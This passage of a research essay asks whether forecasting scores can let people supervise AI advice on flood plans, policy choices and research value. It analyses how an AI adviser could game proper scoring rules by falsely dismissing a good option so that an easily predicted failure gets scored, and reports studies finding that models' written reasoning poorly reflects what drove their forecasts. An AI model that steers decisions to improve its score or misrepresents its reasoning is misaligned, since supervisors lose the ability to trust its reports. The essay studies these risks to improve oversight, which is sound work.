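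The researchers then removed news articles from the model's instructions one at a time. In 460 cases, this moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The researchers averaged only three answers per version, so some of the shifts in probability may be random. Even so, the written reasoning was a poor guide to which evidence mattered. Changes in the forecast correlated at 0.57 with changes in the probe's reading and at 0.22 with changes in the text.

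The model disclosed its use of false evidence more often. When the researchers inserted a made-up article, the model adopted the article's claim and cited the article on 81% of questions. It adopted the claim without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. The citation would usually have warned a supervisor who knew the article was false.

In another test, a larger model in the same family had to answer before writing any reasoning. On 67% of questions it gave the same answer it usually gave after reasoning, and reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Much of what a supervisor reads may therefore explain an answer the model had already reached. The same could be true of a plan's stated reasons for preferring a barrier. If researchers had enough graded plans to train a probe, it might show that the plan is probably bad, but not which part to fix.

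### Widening the outcome

A question can yield more information if it is open-ended, like OpenForecaster's training questions. "Who will be Nepal's next prime minister?" has many possible answers, and if 32 answers are equally likely, learning the outcome provides five bits. The forecaster also has to think of the right answer, which tests for one of the plan's possible faults, leaving out an option.

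Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, use questions like this in a backtest that replays the news day by day. Their AI agents faced 330 questions about events between January and March 2026, and could revise their forecasts each day as news arrived and questions resolved. For each question an agent could name up to five outcomes and give each a probability $p(o)$. If $y$ is the true answer, the score is

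$$1 - \sum_{o}\left(p(o) - \mathbf{1}[o = y]\right)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[o=y]$ is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others, and the sum includes the true answer even if the agent didn't name it. Higher is better, and an agent that gives no forecast scores 0. If an agent gives candidate A 50% and candidate B 30%, and an unlisted candidate C wins, it scores $1 - (0.25 + 0.09 + 1) = -0.34$. If it had put its remaining 20% on C, it would have scored 0.02.

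The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, ranked the right answer first on 25% of questions. Several agents scored below zero, so they would have done better by not answering.

The replay also shows how early mistakes persist, which matters in long work. Some agents treated their own earlier notes as established fact and became overconfident. When the researchers started five agents from the weakest one's forecasts, none got its score back to zero by the end, although the agents could see that those forecasts were scoring badly. GPT-5.5 also got more questions right when it answered each one afresh the day before it resolved (31%) than when it had been updating its forecasts all along (25%).

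However, the agents in FutureSim can't change what happens. Goel and colleagues chose this restriction so that they could use real events without simulating how the agents' actions would have changed them. An agent can forecast a flood, for example, but can't build a barrier and find out whether it works.

Questions about quantities also give fuller outcomes. A forecaster can state the river's peak level as three quantiles, such as a 25% chance that it stays below 3.0 metres, 50% below 3.6 and 75% below 4.4. For a quantile $q$ at level $\alpha$ and an actual level $x$, the usual penalty, called pinball loss, is

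$$\alpha\max(x-q,0) + (1-\alpha)\max(q-x,0).$$

The average penalty over the three quantiles is 0.12 if the river peaks at 3.6 metres and 0.55 if it peaks at 5.0 metres. This shows how far off the forecast was and in which direction, but still not which part of the reasoning was at fault.

### Splitting a report into claims

Researchers could also break the 40-page plan into many small claims and check each one. *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a test of AI data analysis, does this with an instruction to skip hedges and rhetorical sentences and extract at most ten claims from a report, each a single fact such as a number, date or direction. Other methods keep more of the meaning. The one in *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) preserves causes, conditions, uncertainty and attribution, so "officials said the pumps work" doesn't turn into "the pumps work".

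| In the flood plan | After splitting |
|---|---|
| "Builders will finish the barrier by June 2028" | Survives and resolves |
| "The barrier works only if the pumps have power" | Survives if the claim keeps its condition |
| "The river will probably flood the centre" | Survives only if someone turns "probably" into a number |
| Three pages on the barrier and a footnote on the drains | Lost, because emphasis is not a claim |
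| No mention of moving the substation | Lost, because there is no sentence to extract |

Splitting also loses the connections between claims. If a plan depends on ten claims and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from zero, if some claims make others less likely, to 90%, if they all depend on the same fact. It is 35% if the claims are independent. Even if 39 of a plan's 40 claims are true, the false one can ruin the plan if the rest of the plan depends on it.

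Good and bad forecasters may differ most in how they make these connections. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, an AI judge rated models' forecasting on five aspects. GPT-5 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same on extracting evidence and only 0.12 apart on choosing sources, but 0.95 apart on putting the evidence together.

Researchers can include some connections by choosing the claims more carefully. For example, they can split a forecasting question into smaller ones that bear on it, as FutureSearch did in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), where each sub-question has its own resolution rules. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) instructs models to name the cruxes of a forecast, the points it depends on, but requires them to be objective facts rather than beliefs or methodology. That excludes disputes about framing, such as whether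 a flood plan should measure harm by property values or by the number of people who lose their homes.

Judging the connections directly usually means relying on someone's opinion again. *ReportLogic* (2026) trains an AI judge to compare reports on eight aspects of their logic. Adding headings, numbering or "evidence" labels can make a report look better organised without adding support for its conclusions (*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, 2026).

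### Scoring explanations and questions

Forecast outcomes can also help to grade explanations. Karger and colleagues propose tournaments in which teams try to improve each other's forecasts. An explanation earns points according to how much it improves its readers' Brier scores. If a reader's forecast moves from $p$ to $p'$ and the outcome is $o$, the explanation earns

$$(p-o)^2 - (p'-o)^2.$$

When an explanation is scored by how much it reduces a reader's squared error, one that moves the reader from 40% to 65% scores $0.36 - 0.1225 = 0.2375$ if the event happens and $-0.2625$ if it doesn't. If the true chance is 62%, it scores about 0.05 on average. This rule penalises persuasive explanations that mislead, but a false explanation that happens to move readers in the right direction scores as well as a true one.

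Readers are not very good at identifying accurate forecasts from their explanations. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 55,463 forecasts with written explanations from the US intelligence tournament of 2011–2015. They had GPT-4o score each explanation for 60 patterns, such as use of statistics, oversimplification and extreme confidence, and combined these into one score. The combined score had a correlation with accuracy of 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters' averages. The correlation for single forecasts is low partly because chance affects each outcome.

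On a subset of 5,190 explanations that other forecasters had rated, the human ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.07 and the AI's scores at 0.23. The raters favoured longer explanations, though length was almost unrelated to accuracy, and they gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the clearest warning sign of a bad forecast. In a second dataset, where raters judged how helpful an explanation was, their ratings did slightly better than the AI's scores on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16). Both methods were generally better at identifying weak forecasts than the best ones.

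This could help a supervisor screen out bad advice, but half of the explanations in the main dataset were 35 words or shorter, so the results may not carry over to a 40-page plan. An AI trained to score well on these patterns might also learn to imitate good reasoning without actually reasoning well.

Forecasters can also estimate which questions are worth asking. Karger and colleagues suggest considering how much the answer to one question would change forecasts on another, relative to how much forecasters disagree. In their illustration, the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 is 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030 and 10% if it doesn't, but the chance is the same whether or not the Boston Red Sox win the World Series.

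The Forecasting Research Institute tested a related idea, value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to one question to change a larger belief. There are several ways to calculate it. One that fits the Brier score uses the probability $c$ that the answer is yes, and the person's larger belief after a yes ($u_1$) and after a no ($u_0$):

$$\text{value} = c(1-c)(u_1-u_0)^2.$$

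Suppose the flood plan's supervisor thinks the barrier has a 60% chance of being worthwhile. The council has a 50% chance of approving a new reservoir upstream. Approval would lower the supervisor's estimate to 45%, and rejection would raise it to 75%. Learning the council's decision would reduce the supervisor's uncertainty by 0.0225 on average, about 9% of the total of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Learning whether a different event will happen, one that would lower the estimate to 5% but has only a 1% chance, would reduce the uncertainty by about 1% on average. The supervisor should therefore check the plan's claims about the reservoir first.

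In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the responses into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answer to each question would change their own views. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting sites (p = 0.025).

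Even the best question would resolve only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and the best popular question would resolve 0.28%. The superforecasters spent at most a minute on each estimate, and nobody will know until at least 2030 whether they change their minds as they expected to. The method also starts from a larger question that someone has already chosen, so it could show that the reservoir matters to whether the barrier is worthwhile, but not that the town should have been asking about its drains.

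### The case for a narrow outcome

Defenders of forecasting questions can reply that a narrow outcome makes the measurement reliable. Richer formats tend to need judges, and judges disagree. In Karvetski and colleagues' main dataset, two people's ratings of the same explanations had an average correlation of only 0.33, although all the raters were forecasters using the same guidelines. An experimenter testing a method of supervision may prefer a reliable measure of part of the problem to an unreliable measure of all of it.

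Many large decisions also depend on a few probabilities, and McCaslin and colleagues observe that a few important questions often guide what policymakers do. Suppose the barrier costs £30 million and would prevent £80 million of damage if the river floods the centre in the next six years. If we ignore later benefits, the barrier is worth building if the chance of a flood is above $30/80 = 37.5\%$. Both 62% and the mistaken 90% are well above that, so the error on page 30 doesn't change the decision. A supervisor who could trust the forecast to within 20 percentage points would have little need to check how the AI arrived at it.

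But this calculation compares the barrier only with doing nothing. Suppose that moving the substation and the clinic would cost £10 million and prevent £60 million of the damage. With a 62% chance of a flood, the expected net benefit is £27.2 million for moving them and £19.6 million for the barrier. The two options would tie at £50 million if a flood were certain, and the barrier is worse at any lower probability. A supervisor could therefore have a perfect forecast of the flood and still approve the wrong plan. The defenders' reply is most convincing when the options are already fixed, as when a regulator must approve or reject a drug.

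## Can forecasts check advice about which policy to choose?

Once a town has settled on a list of options, policy advice looks much more like forecasting. The town could ask an AI how much flood damage to expect if it builds a barrier and how much if it moves the substation, then choose the better option. If this worked, an AI that forecasts far better than any person would let people make far better decisions than they can now.

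Forecasts like these are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some event or action happens first. Alexander reports that the AI forecasting companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer them.

The town can take only one option, so if it builds the barrier, the forecast about the barrier eventually resolves but the forecast about moving the substation never does. After 100 such decisions, a supervisor who always followed the AI's advice would have 100 scored forecasts about options the AI favoured and none about options it advised against. If the AI underrated moving the substation every time, the supervisor couldn't detect this from the outcomes.

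### Accurate conditional forecasts can mislead

Even perfectly accurate conditional forecasts can favour the wrong policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is convinced that mandates save lives may still expect more deaths if there is a mandate than if there isn't.

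Here is an example with made-up numbers.

| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this kind of wave | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the government responds with a mandate | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths without a mandate | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 80,000 | 16,000 |

The mandate cuts deaths by a fifth in both kinds of wave. But if there is a mandate, the wave is probably severe, so the expected number of deaths in thousands is

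$$0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 16 = 67.2.$$

If there is no mandate, the wave is probably mild, and the expected number is

$$0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 20 = 36.$$

A minister who compared these two correct forecasts would conclude that mandates nearly double the number of deaths. The severity of the wave affects both the policy and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. The minister needs to know how many people would die with and without a mandate if the government made that choice regardless of the wave's severity. The answer is 48,000 with a mandate and 60,000 without. The forecasts gave $P(A \mid B)$, the chance of $A$ when we see $B$ happen, but the minister needs $P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(B))$, the chance of $A$ if we make $B$ happen.

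Scoring the forecasts doesn't help, because a proper score rewards the misleading answer. In this example, the answer to "If there is a mandate, will more than 50,000 people die?" is yes in every severe wave and no in every mild one, with or without a mandate. The useful answer for the minister is therefore 50% either way. But the question resolves only when there is a mandate, and then the answer is yes 80% of the time. A forecaster who says 80% expects a Brier score of 0.16, while one who gives the useful answer of 50% gets a worse score of 0.25.

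It helps to ask about a decision that will be made before the outcome could influence it, such as one next week. But decisions are also evidence about the people who make them. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of a forecast of nuclear war if the US president sends the military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The forecast would be high partly because of the no-fly zone itself, and partly because a president who ordered one might be inclined to take other risks.

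#### Asking a better question

Karger and colleagues change the wording to ask what the outcome would be if the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else staying the same in the short run. Forecasters can then ignore the politics that would lead to a mandate and think only about its effect on the disease. The policy has to start immediately because if the mandate began a year from now, forecasters would also have to guess what the epidemic would be like by then.

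One version subtracts the forecast of deaths under an immediate mandate from an ordinary forecast of deaths, but the ordinary forecast already allows for the chance of a mandate. In the example, the ordinary forecast would be 51,600 deaths, so an immediate mandate would seem to save only 3,600 lives instead of 12,000. Karger and colleagues note this problem and suggest also asking what would happen without immediate implementation.

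Better wording gets forecasters to answer the right question, but their answers still can't be checked, because governments don't impose mandates with everything else held equal. The researchers therefore scored forecasters on how well they predicted one another's answers rather than what happened.

Another approach is to build the causal answer from many conditional forecasts. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested this to Alexander. In the mandate example, the AI would forecast deaths separately for severe and mild waves, with and without a mandate, and then give each kind of wave a weight of 50%. This gives the correct answers of 48,000 and 60,000. Ten yes-or-no background factors would produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. Forecasting them all would be absurd to ask of a person but little work for an AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something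 like this, but he knows of no studies of how well it works.

The method fails if the AI leaves out a factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. To trust the result, a supervisor has to judge whether anything is missing from the list, which was also one of the hardest parts of checking the 40-page flood plan. Outcomes would help little, because only one combination of factors and policy can occur, so only one of the 2,048 forecasts would resolve.

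### When the forecast decides the choice

A second problem appears when people act on the forecasts, because the adviser can then influence which of its forecasts gets a score.

Suppose a town will pick whichever flood defence has the higher forecast chance of working. The AI correctly believes that a barrier has a 60% chance and a wall of sandbags has a 5% chance. If it says so, the town builds the barrier, and the AI's expected Brier score (lower is better) is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If it says the barrier has no chance, the town chooses the sandbags, and the AI's expected score improves to $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. The AI scores better by steering the town towards a near-certain failure, because failure is easy to predict. Its record would look excellent, and its false forecast about the barrier would never be scored. An AI trained on such scores could learn to do this without anyone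 intending it.

Othman and Sandholm pointed out this kind of problem in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that it also affects groups of advisers who earn money by improving one another's forecasts. In the paper's example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy. The group currently forecasts a two-thirds chance that solar would make a profit and a two-fifths chance that wind would. The last expert to speak agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance.

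If the expert says this, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing, because the expert improved only the solar forecast, which never resolves. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the expert can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast. So the expert profits by talking the company into what the expert thinks is the worse investment.

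#### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The decision maker gives every option some chance of selection, and then divides the score for the chosen option by the chance it had. If the town had a chance $\phi$ of picking an option with a forecast of $p$, and the outcome was $o$, the adviser's score is

$$\frac{1}{\phi}(p-o)^2.$$

They compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. But if every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant gives more weight to marks on questions that were less likely to be chosen, students can expect the same grade as if the assistant had marked everything.

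In the flood example, suppose the town takes the higher-rated option 98% of the time and the other one 2% of the time. On average, the extra weight on each score cancels out the chance of selection, so both forecasts count in full. An honest AI has an expected total of $0.24 + 0.0475 \approx 0.29$. If it instead says the barrier has no chance of working, its forecast for the barrier has an expected Brier score of 0.6, and its total worsens to about 0.65. Choosing at random isn't enough without the extra weight, because the dishonest AI would still score much better, at 0.06 against 0.24.

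The drawback is that an option the town picks 2% of the time gets 50 times the weight. If the AI's forecasts for that option always had a Brier score of 0.2, its weighted score would be 10 in one decision out of 50 and zero in the rest. The average is the correct 0.2, but the standard deviation is 1.4, seven times as large. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average would take 4,900 decisions, compared with 100 if the town tossed a fair coin. But tossing a fair coin would also make the town try the worse option more often.

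| Chance of taking the lower-rated option | Weight on its score | Decisions needed | Average loss in the chance of a working defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 4,900 | 1.1 points |
| 10% | 10 | 900 | 5.5 points |
| 50% | 2 | 100 | 27.5 points |

Even a loss of 1.1 points means that one town in 50 builds a sandbag wall that almost certainly won't work. The advisers must also believe that the town would build the wall. Few governments could make that promise about a flood defence, though a tax office could easily make it about two versions of a reminder letter.

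An office that sends the two letters at random is running a randomised trial, which is useful for testing advisers. Both options happen, so forecasts about both resolve. Because chance decides who gets which letter, any difference in results can be attributed to the letters. Dynomight notes that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but that randomised trials suggest the vitamin itself has at most a small effect. An AI that could predict the results of such trials in advance would show that it understood causes. Supervisors could practise on these questions, but only for policies that somebody can try out on many people or places.

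#### Paying for recommendations instead

Chen and colleagues also consider a simpler arrangement, in which the company asks one expert to recommend an option and shares the profit. The expert then wants what the company wants, so the company can follow the advice every time. But this makes the advice much harder to supervise, because the town would find out how well the recommended option did but would have no forecasts to compare with the result and no way to tell whether another option would have done better. The arrangement also doesn't extend easily to several advisers who disagree, such as two AIs arguing the case.

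All of this assumes that the adviser cares only about its score. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) considers a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is too high, in which case the mayor will hire a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. If the forecaster privately gains £100 when the mayor hires the hall, the mayor can restore the incentive to be honest by paying the forecaster £100 less in that case, so that the pay and the private gain add up to a proper score.

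The mayor needs to know how much the forecaster gains. Boutilier shows that a rough idea of this gain is enough to limit how far the forecaster will misreport, but a supervisor may have no idea what an AI adviser is trying to achieve. The ceremony is also an easier case than the flood defence, because the mayor's decision doesn't affect whether it rains, so every forecast can be checked.

### Forecasting a proxy

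*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes a way to avoid taking a bad option on purpose. The adviser forecasts something related to each option's success that the decision maker can observe without choosing the option. For example, the town might have an independent engineer test a scale model of each flood defence and keep the results secret until the AI has forecast them. The AI's score then depends on the test results, not on the town's choice, so the town can always take the best option.

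In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the decision maker's own information plays this part. It is favourable two thirds of the time for an option that will succeed and one third of the time for one that will fail. An adviser who gives an option a probability $q$ of success should therefore forecast a favourable test with probability

$$\tfrac{2}{3}q + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-q) = \frac{1+q}{3}.$$

For the barrier, with $q = 0.6$, this is 53%, and the town can work backwards from that to recover the 60%. The simulated decision makers and advisers learned to choose about as well as an ideal reasoner who had everyone's information.

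However, the proxy gives the adviser a weaker reason to be honest. An AI that wanted to make the barrier seem hopeless would have to forecast 33% for the test instead of 53%, which would worsen its expected Brier score by $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The same lie in a direct forecast of the barrier's success would worsen it by $0.6^2 = 0.36$. In this set-up, the proxy makes the penalty for every lie nine times smaller, and if the AI has any other reason to prefer the sandbags, a penalty of 0.04 may not be enough to stop it from lying.

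The proxy also has to be right about the options, independently of the adviser's errors. Wang and Pfeiffer assume that each person's information is independent of the others' once we know how the option will turn out. If the engineer's model leaves out the blocked drains, an AI whose own forecast accounts for them will still score best by predicting the flawed test's result. When the proxy is the supervisor's own opinion, the AI learns to predict that opinion. This is close to training on approval, and it fails in the same cases, when the supervisor is wrong.

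### The dispute over decision markets

The same problems are central to an argument about decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders bet on an outcome under each option, the decision maker looks at the prices and chooses, and the organisers refund bets on the options not taken. Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy. The argument also applies to AI advice because an AI that gives conditional forecasts can replace the traders but has the same difficulties.

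Dynomight's main criticism is that the refunds distort prices. For example, there could be markets on two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B has either two heads (59% likely) or two tails. Nobody knows which at first, but traders may find out before the markets close. The organisers will flip the coin with the higher price and pay $1 per contract if it lands heads.

1. If B always lands heads, its price will rise above A's, the organisers will flip it and each contract will pay $1.
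2. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organisers will flip A instead, and anyone holding a contract on B will get their money back.
3. So buying B at any price below $1 can make money and can't lose it.

Traders will therefore pay more for B, although A is more likely to land heads. Dynomight also proves that no other payout rule fixes this if the organisers always cancel bets on low-priced options. The proof doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues' method, because it gives even unpopular options a chance of going ahead.

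Somebody then ran the experiment with a real market and revealed the truth about B a day before the market closed. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A, as predicted, but the prices were right by the close.

Hanson accepts that the early prices were badly biased, but calls the flaw minor because it occurs only when new information arrives after the market sets a price and somebody then uses that information to make the decision. If the decision comes straight after the prices, with nothing learned in between, the bias disappears. When nobody knows in advance when the decision will come, Hanson would run a new market before each time the decision could be made, with "wait" as one of the options.

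The mandate example fits this diagnosis. The forecasts misled because the government would know how severe the wave was before deciding, but the forecasters didn't. If they had known the wave was severe, they would have forecast 80,000 deaths with a mandate and 100,000 without, and the comparison would have been correct. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson therefore recommends letting people with inside knowledge trade, or letting the market make the decision. Hanson also argues that the bias rarely reverses the advice. It took a specially built example to produce prices that favoured keeping a chief executive whom the company should have fired.

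For an AI adviser, the equivalent of insider trading is to give the AI everything the decision maker knows. That is practical for documents, but less so for a minister's unspoken reasons. Choosing the policy automatically from the forecasts removes the confounding, but it again gives the AI an incentive to steer the choice and leaves the supervisor with nothing to decide.

Hanson's other suggestion is to reject at random about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise have approved. This is cheaper than adopting bad proposals at random, because doing nothing is usually safe. A reader of the post asked whether the forecasts would have to be about the random rejections specifically, and the mandate example shows that they would:

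- Forecasts given any absence of a mandate would be about 38,000 deaths, against 67,200 with one. Most of the waves without a mandate would still be mild, so the comparison would still be wrong.
- Forecasts given that the government was about to impose a mandate and cancelled it at random would be 84,000. Compared with 67,200, this correctly shows the mandate cutting deaths by a fifth.

These forecasts would resolve in only 2.5% of waves, so the earlier problem of rare outcomes and heavy weights would recur. Doing nothing would also not be the safe choice in this case, and the random rejection would lead to 16,800 additional deaths on average.

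Other critics doubt that a repair is possible. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the success of ordinary prediction markets is little evidence that decision markets would work, because ordinary markets have no effect on the events that traders bet on. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to raise the market price of one's own proposal without making it more valuable, and concludes that human reviewers still have to screen proposals. If that is right, supervision falls to those reviewers, who must judge proposals before the outcomes are known.

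### How AI systems do on conditional questions

AI forecasters may also be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the questions. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement. In November 2026 they thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was ahead of the average intelligent person. They planned to have results from a new benchmark within a few months.

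So AI matches superforecasters on ordinary questions, but not yet on the conditional forecasts that policy advice needs. A supervisor who trusted an AI's conditional forecasts because of its ForecastBench record would be relying on a measure of a different skill.

#### Replaying the choice

In the real world, we can observe the results of only the policy that was chosen. The institute's work with the strategy game *Freeciv* avoids this problem because researchers can copy a saved game, change one thing and continue both versions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark. Forecasters read a report on the state of a game at turn 60, with tables of each civilisation's cities, technologies and treasury, and answer questions about what will happen 30 to 210 turns later.

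Two small pilots tested conditional forecasts, one by switching a civilisation's government to a republic and the other by adding 500 gold to its treasury. The researchers asked each model for a forecast with and without knowledge of the change, and compared both with what happened in the changed game. All nine models did better when they knew about the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

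That is a low bar, because it shows only that taking account of the change was better than ignoring it. The models weren't good at forecasting the game even on ordinary yes-or-no questions, where their average Brier scores ran from 0.220 to 0.313. The weakest did worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. They could read the reports almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in the forecasting.

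Results from another model, Claude Opus 4.5, give more reason for caution. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" that changed nothing. When the "if" introduced the switch to a republic, the score worsened to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responded to the change and not just to the word "if". It may have responded badly, though, since answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

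The researchers describe the pilots as demonstrations and have not yet released the part of the benchmark that would measure confounding. That part would collect many games and record what happens when a civilisation becomes a republic on its own. A civilisation must first discover the necessary technology, so those that do become republics may already be doing well. Comparing their results with those of civilisations that the researchers switched to a republic would show how far a conditional forecast differs from a causal one, and whether an AI can distinguish them.

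Researchers could also use the game to test supervision of advice directly. An AI would advise for or against becoming a republic, a person would question it and decide, and the researchers would play out both choices many times. The replays would show whether the person picked the better option, which no real policy decision can show. If success rates are near 50%, reliably detecting a 20-point difference between the two choices takes about 100 replays of each, and a 5-point difference takes about 1,600. Researchers would know which choice was worse, so they could assign some AIs to argue for it.

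People may need training before they can take part. In a pilot with ten participants and 24 questions about quantities such as treasury size, the group's average forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

The results of such an experiment would apply to real policy only to the extent that the game resembles the world. Models that did well on ForecastBench's data-based questions also tended to do well in the game, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Alexander suggests that even if the real world is harder to forecast, the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts might be about the same in both. But the opponents in *Freeciv* follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill against them may not carry over to opponents who adapt. Governments, companies and voters all adapt to policies, and predicting how is often the hardest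 part of advising on them.

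## Can forecasts check judgments of research value?

Advice about research is easier to test than advice about flood defences in one way, because an experiment on a computer can fail without causing a flood and may take only days. But a supervisor who asks an AI whether a project is a good idea could mean several different things. Suppose a lab can afford one project this year, and its AI adviser recommends having chatbots answer each question in two languages and compare the answers before replying.

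| What the supervisor might ask | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Will this experiment give the predicted result? | Running it, to see whether errors on a named test fall by a tenth, for example |
| Will the idea work when somebody carries it out? | A finished project, compared with the best existing methods |
| Will other researchers take it up? | Papers that build on the idea within, say, two years |
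| Was it worth doing instead of something else? | The results of the projects the lab gave up |

Researchers can write resolution rules for each of the first three questions. The question of whether the project was worth doing never resolves, because nobody sees how the alternative would have gone, as with the flood defence the town didn't choose. A lab could carry out two rival projects and compare them, but it would have spent money that could have funded a third.

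### Predicting results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can predict the results of machine learning experiments. The AI read descriptions of two ideas, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and predicted which would do better on most of a set of standard tests. The best system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and combined with a program that looked up related papers, picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Each new pair had at least one idea that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

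Leading models without this training scored about 50% or less. The researchers asked about each pair once in each order and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so these models may have had a little skill at the task.

Twenty-five researchers judged 45 of the pairs, with five people voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the AI on 29 (64.4%). The seven-pair difference is not statistically significant if we treat the two results as separate samples. A team of the best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, got 27 right. Still, the experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and did no better than chance, so they would have struggled to tell when the AI was wrong.

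Papers usually report that their new method performed best, so an AI could score well by recognising the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy did not depend on which idea was newer. They also had a language model suggest other possible shortcuts, such as favouring the more mathematical idea, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The system may therefore rely somewhat on superficial features, but most of its skill remained without them.

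The test closest to real use was much smaller, with 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. The system got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well 8% of the time.

The successful system also gives no reasons, so a supervisor could check its record but couldn't question it about a particular idea. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before choosing, accuracy was only 48%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, and includes an example in which the model explains its choice. A supervisor could question such an explanation, but it may not reflect what drove the answer, as Sarfati and colleagues found with forecasts.

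### When researchers carry the ideas out

A project can fail for reasons that have little to do with the central idea, such as cost or a badly designed experiment. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a project idea. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the papers, and the table compares their scores with earlier ratings of the written proposals.

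| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more than the human ideas' ratings on all four measures. The human ideas ended up with higher ratings, but the difference is not significant when each idea counts once. A funder who relied on the first ratings would have preferred the AI ideas and got projects that were no better and possibly worse.

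The early ratings also poorly predicted how individual ideas would be rated later. The correlation between an idea's early and later overall ratings was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With so few ideas, the study could have missed a moderate correlation by chance, but there was no sign that experts could identify the best ideas from the proposals.

Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw results, they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Six of the AI proposals included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages. The researchers replaced these with automatic evaluations to save time and money, but leaving out those six proposals didn't change the findings.

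The AI ideas came from a 2024 model and covered only ways of prompting chatbots, so the study is weak evidence about how good AI's ideas are now. The problem it found with rating proposals may well remain, since a better model could also write more appealing proposals.

Resolving questions this way is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per project, not counting the cost of reviewing and computing. The result is also partly a matter of opinion, because reviewers still had to decide how good each finished project was.

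### What other researchers take up

Later papers can show whether a field pursued an idea. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models recent papers on 52 machine-learning topics and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue next. They repeated this for 12 monthly cutoffs. An AI judge looked for papers from the three to four months after each cutoff that addressed the same problem with a similar method.

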